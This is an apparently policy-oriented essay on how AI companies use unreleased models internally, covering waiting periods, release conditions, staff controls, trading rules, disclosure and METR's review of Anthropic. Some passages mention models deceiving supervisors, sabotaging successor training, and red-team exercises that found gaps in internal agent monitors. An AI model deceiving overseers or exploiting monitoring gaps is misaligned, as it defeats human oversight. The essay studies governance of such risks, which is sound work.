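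The total effect may still be modest. Gould and Bostock tested a 60-day wait in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). In the model, the wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, much less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped slower development might provide. Lifland, who works on the same model, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

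Both estimates rely on the same model, so they are not independent. Lifland also assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, which leaves room for evasion. If the threshold were 3 AECI points, a company could give its researchers a series of snapshots, each 2 points better than the last, and never have to wait unless the law added the steps together.

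Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. Lotz reports that it will wait 14 days before using a model that "advances the frontier" for research into improving future models. At the recent pace, Anthropic's models gain about 1.1 AECI points in that time. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The Straits Times sees the difference between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. A company that waits alone loses ground, which is a good reason for a law that binds all of them. But Anthropic has not yet shown that a 60-day wait is commercially bearable.

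The company also postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said this let it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The postponement may therefore improve security more than it slows overall progress.

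None of this gives outsiders earlier access. During the wait, staff could still use the new model for mathematics, product development or anything else that does not improve future models. If the rule had been in force in November, Levent Alpöge could still have used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### Making release a condition

Two days after Amodei's essay, Patel proposed an amendment that would bar developers from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. He thinks this would help developers find alignment problems, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, and prevent one company from concentrating power. He also thinks it would make companies race less, as long as it applied to the whole industry.

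Brinton proposed a simpler rule in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, a week before Amodei's essay. Companies could use a model for their own AI research as soon as it was publicly released, but not before. Brinton argues that the current lag between internal use and public release reduces transparency and unnecessarily intensifies the race between companies. He thinks his rule would preserve most of the companies' revenue and keep the United States ahead of China, but accepts that it would not slow progress enough by itself.

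Applying the proposals to Mythos Preview shows how much they differ. In the table, each waiting period starts on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic first opened the model to staff. The release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9 counts as the public release because Patel would let staff use Mythos for AI research if Fable were public.

| Rule | First day staff could use the model for AI research | Days after February 24 |
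|---|---|---|
| No restriction | February 24 | 0 |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | March 10 | 14 |
| Amodei's proposed law | April 25 to May 25 | 60 to 90 |
| Brinton's rule | June 9 | 105 |
| Patel's amendment | September 7 | 195 |

The dates assume that Anthropic would have released Fable 5 on the same day under every rule. It would probably have released the model sooner under Brinton's rule or Patel's, because waiting to release it would also have delayed its own research. Even so, Patel's amendment is much stricter than Amodei's proposal. By September 7, the next version, Mythos 5.1, already existed. Anthropic's AI researchers would often have used an older model than its customers had, the opposite of what happens now.

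This pressure to release is both the main advantage and the main danger of tying research to public access. Under Amodei's proposal, a company can delay release without slowing its own research, so it has no new reason to hurry, but the public may wait indefinitely. Under the other two rules, a company that wants to use its new model must offer it to everyone, perhaps before the safeguards are ready. Some of the employees Mills spoke to already feared that executives would put profit before safety. Either of these two rules would work better if somebody outside the company had to approve each release.

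A law would also have to define a public release. A company could charge a hundred times the price of Fable 5.2, or offer a version that refuses most difficult tasks, and claim that the model was public. AI research is just as hard to define. An engineer who uses a new model to repair the software that assigns computers to experiments is helping to build the next model, even though she isn't designing it. A strict version of Brinton's rule might also stop safety researchers from using the newest model, although their work could make its release safer.

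### Is public release the easier test?

Patel defends his amendment by claiming that any problem a company must solve before releasing a model is one it must also solve before using the model to help build its successor. If so, any model safe enough for AI research is also safe enough to release, and his rule burdens a careful company very little. He argues, for example, that a monitor that fails to detect a model helping someone make a biological weapon could hardly be trusted to detect a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data.

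The claim is too strong, because a public model has to withstand many more hostile users. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, three of whom would misuse a model, and 100 million customers, 1,000 of whom would. If each potential misuser has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the expected number of successes is 0.03 among staff and 10 among customers. The company also knows who its staff are, can read their requests and can dismiss them. Safeguards that are adequate for employees may therefore be far too weak for the public.

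A model can be unfit for public release but still suitable for internal use. Nobody should release a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones, if it can give expert help with weapons. But the same model might work honestly for a researcher who asks it to improve a training program. Its fault is that it obeys everybody, which matters much less when only trusted people can give it instructions. Similarly, a filter that recognises dangerous biology questions is essential for a public model but does little to protect the training of the next one.

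Patel partly accepts this. He says companies should take the time to build safeguards against misuse, and in his example of Fable and Mythos, the public version can have more safeguards than the staff version. This makes his amendment more practical, but it means conceding that a public release requires safety work that research use does not.

His claim is much more convincing when the problem is the model itself. A model that deceives the people supervising it is dangerous wherever it runs, and during AI research it could also corrupt its successor or weaken the systems meant to contain it. Having few users does little to prevent this. If the leaked letter is accurate and Anthropic accounts for a third of all Claude use, a fault that appears once in a million tasks would appear inside the company about half as often as among all its customers.

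Whether staff should use a withheld model therefore depends largely on why the company withheld it. If the company fears misuse by outsiders, as with Mythos Preview, it can still let trusted staff use the model, although the reckless behaviour that staff found in Mythos Preview was a separate reason for caution. The employees in Mills's article feared that people could not control the newest models. If they are right, companies should not be using those models to build more powerful ones, and keeping the models internal would not remove the most serious danger.

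AdamYedidia, a LessWrong user who found Patel's essay very convincing overall, restates the argument without the subset claim. In this version, public release is risky, but using a model to build its successor is riskier, so a company should take the smaller risk first. The objection about hostile users does not refute this version, but the argument depends on how one compares the two risks. If a public model helped somebody start a pandemic, millions of people could die. Losing control of a model's successor could be worse, but nobody can estimate the chance of either with much confidence.

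AdamYedidia also doubts Patel's suggestion that a trouble-free period in public would be strong evidence that a model is safe for AI research. Patel's own proposal gives good reason for this doubt, because customers can't observe how the model behaves when it does frontier AI research if the public version refuses to do it. Ninety days of public use would reveal a lot about whether the model follows instructions, resists misuse and reports its mistakes honestly. But to learn whether it would sabotage its successor's training, a company would still have to test it on AI research, under close supervision, before relying on the results.

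## What controls and disclosure are justified?

Supervising a model while it does AI research helps a company learn whether the model is trustworthy, but the company must also be able to trust the people who use it. Most employees use an unreleased model for the work their company wants done, so rules on their use can easily do more harm than good.

A control is worth having if it prevents a definite harm, if someone has a reasonable chance of discovering a breach, and if its drawbacks are less serious than the harm. The drawbacks include slower work, less privacy for staff and the exposure of trade secrets.

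The chance of discovery does not always have to be high. Suppose an employee could gain an amount G by breaking a rule. If the company found out, the employee would have to repay G and would also lose L, mainly in salary and future shares. Breaking the rule is then unprofitable on average if

chance of discovery > G / (G + L)

If an employee would make $50,000 from a trade but lose $500,000 if caught, the trade loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds about 9%. For an employee who is about to resign and would lose only $50,000, that threshold is 50%. Employment contracts should therefore let the company recover the profit after an employee leaves.

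### Access and oversight

Stix and colleagues recommend written policies on who may use advanced internal systems and under what conditions. Access would be tiered by each person's needs and possibly by security clearance. They expect every safeguard to have weaknesses, so they would combine access limits with several others.

Limiting access reduces the number of people who could steal or misuse a model, but it doesn't reveal misuse by those who still have access, and it leaves fewer people to notice the model's faults. Tiered access would have fewer drawbacks if it limited what people can do with the model instead of who can use it. A recruiter could have the ordinary staff version, while an engineer would need an approved project to use a helpful-only version, change the system prompt or start a thousand agents. Clearances take time and reveal little about whether someone will later be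 tempted by a profitable trade, so they make most sense for the few people who could copy a model's weights.

Stix and colleagues also propose an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's policies through technical monitoring and human review. These bodies would address the harm of managers opening a dangerous model to staff too soon, which rules on individual employees miss.

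The board's membership matters because executives whose shares gain value when research speeds up have a reason to approve almost anything. An outside member with access to the logs, and a written record of each decision, would make a bad approval easier to find. Neither measure needs to slow the company much. Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos Preview took 24 hours, and the outside committee that advised Johnson & Johnson on emergency drug requests also worked to a 24-hour deadline.

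### Logs of use

Rules on how staff may use a model depend on staff honesty unless the company records that use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers monitoring that checks internal use afterwards and safeguards that block actions in advance. Anthropic built these mainly to catch a misbehaving model, but the same records could also be used to see what an employee asked it to do.

Scanning every request for signs of private use would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 3,000 employees each make 50 requests a day, and ten of the 150,000 requests are from employees analysing shares for their own trading. A classifier that detects 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 8 correct alarms and about 1,500 false ones, so reviewers would read about 190 innocent requests for each real case.

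It would be better to keep the logs and search them only for a specific reason, such as a prize claim, a bug bounty payment or a complaint from a colleague. The search could cover one person and a few weeks. Such a search intrudes less on everybody else and is more likely to succeed, because the reviewer knows what to look for.

Monitoring systems also have weaknesses. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's system in another three-week exercise. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working systems, although METR has not verified this. Both exercises concerned AI agents, but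 an employee who knows how the monitoring works might exploit similar gaps. At a minimum, companies should prevent anyone from editing the record of their own model use.

### Personal projects

OpenAI's ban on exploiting company secrets does not clearly cover an employee who uses an unreleased model to analyse public information. A one-sentence rule could cover this by barring staff from using an unreleased model for anything outside their job without written permission.

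Employees would lose little if they couldn't use unreleased models for their own projects, since they could still use public models, which are only about two months behind on average. The company might lose something, because people who play with a model find faults and abilities that planned tests miss. It could keep most of these discoveries by letting employees register their projects on a short form. They would describe the project, name any collaborators and state whether anyone expected to make money. The company could then approve a mathematics project and refuse a trading one.

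Registration would also have helped in the dispute over the Euler equations. A form filed at the start of Levent Alpöge's project with Tristan Buckmaster would have recorded whether they planned to use internal Anthropic models and whether the company had agreed.

Permission should never extend to trading, because the employer's consent could remove the main legal objection to the trade.

### Trading and betting

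Under a pre-approval rule, employees ask a compliance officer before they buy or sell shares. The officer checks each request against a list of companies about which the developer has confidential information. This could stop an employee from selling a security company's shares before the developer announces a model that can hack. The developer could detect breaches fairly well if brokers sent it account statements directly, but not if the employee traded through a secret account.

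Pre-approval of trades intrudes heavily on employees' privacy, since the employer learns about their savings and perhaps their spouses' too. A refusal can also reveal confidential information. An engineer who is refused permission to buy shares in a chip maker will guess that the developer is about to sign a contract with that company.

The list would not help if an employee used an unreleased model to choose a shipping company, because the developer has no confidential information about that company. But the officer could ask every applicant whether an unreleased model had contributed to the decision. A false answer would be a breach in itself, and the developer could use the logs to prove it without deciding whether the model's analysis was confidential or material.

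A stricter alternative is to let staff own only diversified funds and their employer's shares. The company would no longer have to judge individual trades, but thousands of people would lose the ordinary freedom to buy other companies' shares. No public account describes an employee trading with an unreleased model, so the restriction seems excessive for a whole workforce. It may be reasonable for the small group who plan launches or work with a model the company has decided to withhold.

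Many companies ban trading for a set period before important announcements, but the right length for this blackout is hard to choose for frontier models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, so a two-week blackout on shares in security companies would have left them four weeks in which to sell. A blackout on the employer's own shares that lasted from first staff use until public release would be too long. Under that rule, Anthropic's staff could have sold for about two months after the release of Claude Fable 5 in June, but not after August, when they were using Model 2, which had no release date. Preset trading plans suit the employer's shares better because they do not depend on a release date.

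A ban on related prediction-market bets is much easier to justify, because hardly anybody needs to bet on an employer's plans. It should cover launches, test scores, leadership changes and share listings. It should also cover competitors, since staff hear rumours about them, as OpenAI staff did before the Navier–Stokes result. Breaches would be hard to detect. Polymarket's public records do not identify a wallet's owner, and although Kalshi identified the MrBeast editor, an exchange usually doesn't know where its customers work. If a developer gave exchanges a list of its staff, the check would be easy but intrusive. The developer could instead confirm whether a customer whose bets look suspicious works for it.

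### Papers and prize claims

Researchers who use an unreleased model should say so in their papers. They should also name the developer, state roughly how much computing power they used, and explain what people contributed. Readers could then judge the achievement, and other researchers would know whether they could have competed.

A disclosure rule would impose almost no burden, because a paper can credit "an unreleased Anthropic model" without revealing its name or test scores. Anthropic and OpenAI already announce many results from their unreleased models because the publicity helps them. The rule would matter more when an employee had a reason to keep quiet about using the model, for example to win a prize or improve a job application.

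Journals and prize organisers can require this declaration themselves, so it does not depend on the employer. If they doubted a declaration, they could ask the developer to search its logs for the problem. Organisers who want an even contest could also accept only results from models that every entrant could use. That would be sensible for a student competition, but less so for a famous open problem, where a solution is valuable whoever finds it.

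### What to disclose, and to whom

Controls on staff do not reduce the advantage a company gains from using its models first, because the staff who produce that advantage are doing what the company asked. Outsiders can respond to the advantage only if they know about it.

Charnock and colleagues propose a set of disclosures about internally deployed models. They count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. The disclosures fall into four categories. Capabilities covers how internal models compare with public ones and how much of the company's computing goes to the internal ones. Usage covers the tasks these models perform and how long they run without human direction. Safety mitigations covers safeguards and how the company has tested them.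 Governance covers prohibited uses, rules for staff and who has access.

They recommend publishing a summary and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators, but for now they leave developers to decide exactly what goes where. The table applies this principle to most of their questions. It adds the date of first broad staff use and some information about misuse, which are important for understanding who benefits.

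| Category | Public | Regulator | Auditor or evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Approximate lead over public models, date of first broad staff use | Test scores, share of computing that goes to internal models | Raw results and, where possible, the model |
| Usage | Kinds of task | Length of unsupervised runs, share of changes to the training system that an expert reviews | A sample of those changes |
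| Safety mitigations | Kinds of safeguard, whether the company has tested them against attack | Weaknesses and repairs | The monitoring system itself |
| Governance | Approximate number of users, rules on personal use, yearly number of breaches | Serious breaches, warning signs of insider threats | Logs and case files, without names where possible |

The date of first broad staff use is the most useful addition, because it would let anyone calculate the lag. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave the question a lower priority. That makes sense because their purpose is safety, and a model's age is a poor guide to its danger. Their four highest priorities are the behaviour a company watches for, the ways its internal models outperform public ones, its safeguards, and the share of changes to the training system that a human expert reviews.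 None of these concerns access or staff conduct.

Publishing the date immediately could alert competitors to a new model. When a model's origins are sensitive, Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay, and the same could apply here. A company might publish the date on release or after 90 days, whichever came first, so that the public would hear about a model like Model 2 even if it never went on sale. The information is unlikely to be very sensitive, since METR has already published a chart of Anthropic's internal snapshots by date and score.

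Proposals also differ on when companies should make the other disclosures. Reports tied to a model's release would miss models that a company never releases, so Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Maheshwari and colleagues, whose guide comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, would have a developer write a risk report whenever it internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model. The developer would have to argue in the report that the model was safe to deploy. Stix and colleagues would require the developer to give cleared staff and relevant government agencies a system card before internal use begins. Under either of the last two proposals, officials could have learned of Mythos Preview in February 2026, whereas a report issued only every 90 days might have arrived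 after the model's announcement.

Frequent reports could become a burden, and companies might rush them. Maheshwari and colleagues limit the work by using their common format and focusing on the most capable or riskiest internal model. Charnock and colleagues endorse a proposal to scale each report's length to the increase in risk, so that a quarter with little change would need only a short update. They expect most of the work to come when a company draws up its first list of internal models.

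Companies should disclose the warning signs of insider threats mainly to regulators, because a dishonest employee could learn from a public list which behavior to avoid. Publishing the yearly number of breaches would not carry this risk, and it would show whether a company was looking for misuse at all. If a company with thousands of staff reported zero breaches year after year, people would have reason to question how well it detected them.

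Disclosure can also do harm. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a company moving more computing power to internal research could push its competitors to do the same. A duty to publish unflattering findings could discourage a company from looking for them. Charnock and colleagues think summaries and confidential reports would mostly solve these problems. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in exchange for information about internal systems.

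### What METR's work shows about outside review

Disclosures are more useful when somebody can check them, and METR's work at Anthropic from August to October 2026 is the best test of this so far. Besides the data behind its estimates, METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic could decline requests and redact non-public material, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

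The review revealed a difference between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the research speedup at less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) accordingly reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

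The public statement was accurate, and 1.97 is only one indicator. But it is 1.5% below 2, a tiny difference compared with METR's own range of 1.3 to 3. Readers of the public report could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97. That uncertainty mattered because, as METR noted, the company's July models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report could later prove them wrong. That gives some protection against false statements, but a company could still leave the most important number out of an accurate report. Requiring a central estimate and a range for the speed-up would address this and reveal few trade secrets, since a competitor could not work out from a single figure how to achieve it.

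Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of December 4, giving the same reason and calling the information highly commercially sensitive. Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and said the company is still assessing the trade-off.

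Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the evidence. Competitors could use an account of what limits its research to decide where to invest, and faster competitors would make AI more dangerous if safety work is already falling behind. This is a weaker reason not to show the evidence in confidence to anyone besides METR. METR's staff read it, so secure access is clearly possible. A regulator with technical staff and a duty of secrecy could check METR's reasoning, and may be a better audience for raw training data than a committee of politicians. Mowshowitz accepts that the redactions were necessary to get a report at all, but also supports the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

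Other reviews needed far fewer redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report.

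METR's access to Anthropic's research data was much deeper, and the redactions were much heavier. A law that banned redactions might therefore lead companies to show evaluators less. Requiring companies to justify what they remove would be better. For a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic asked METR and an internal team whether its redactions were appropriate. It also said it had removed commercially sensitive text only where the public benefit did not justify revealing it. A rule could make both practices standard. It could also require an expiry date for each redaction, as American officials must set for classified information.

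An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill also has less power to insist on what it asks for. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

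So far, METR has not lost its access by criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and three months later the company let METR see far more. Still, a legal right to the data would be safer than relying on a company's tolerance. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may provide something like that right, although auditors have a reason to please the company that hires them.

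### Five cases

METR was studying the pace of research, so it had no reason to look for employees who used a model for their own purposes. The table shows which controls would be most likely to detect each of five kinds of use.

| Case | Control most likely to reveal it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers use an unreleased model to improve the company's software | Disclosure of capabilities and usage | Outsiders learn of the advantage but do not share it |
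| An employee uses one to solve a problem with a cash prize | Declaration to the organisers, with a log search if they doubt it | Many organisers may not ask |
| An employee has one analyse a shipping company, then buys the shares | Pre-approval that asks about unreleased models, with a log search | A secret brokerage account |
| An employee uses one to build a product for a side business | Registration of personal projects, with a log search once the product appears | The employee may resign before anyone notices |
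| An employee's brother bets on a launch date | An exchange's investigation, backed by a ban on passing on secrets | The brother may use an anonymous wallet |

The engineers have done nothing wrong, so controls on staff should not stop them. If outsiders object to the advantage, they need a policy on what the company may do with its models, not pre-approval or betting rules.

The prize claim is the easiest of the other cases to detect, because the employee has to come forward to collect the money. The product may also become public, but perhaps only after the employee who made it has left, so the company would need to keep its logs for longer than the 30-day minimum some developers have reported. Keeping them for a year would cover most people who resign to start a business, but the company would also have to store a year of everyone else's requests.

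The share purchase is the hardest to discover because the company has no reason to search the logs if the employee hides the account. A clear rule would deter most people with valuable jobs, even if the chance of discovery were about one in ten.

Limiting how many people know a launch date would make a bet like the brother's easier to investigate. If 40 people knew the date, an investigator could check each one for a connection to the winning account, which would be impractical with 3,000. This limit would disrupt work much less than restricting who can use the model, because staff don't need the date to find the model's faults. Logs of model use would not help with the brother's bet, because the employee only had to mention a date. The employer cannot discipline the brother, though an exchange could suspend his account and prosecutors could charge both him and the employee.
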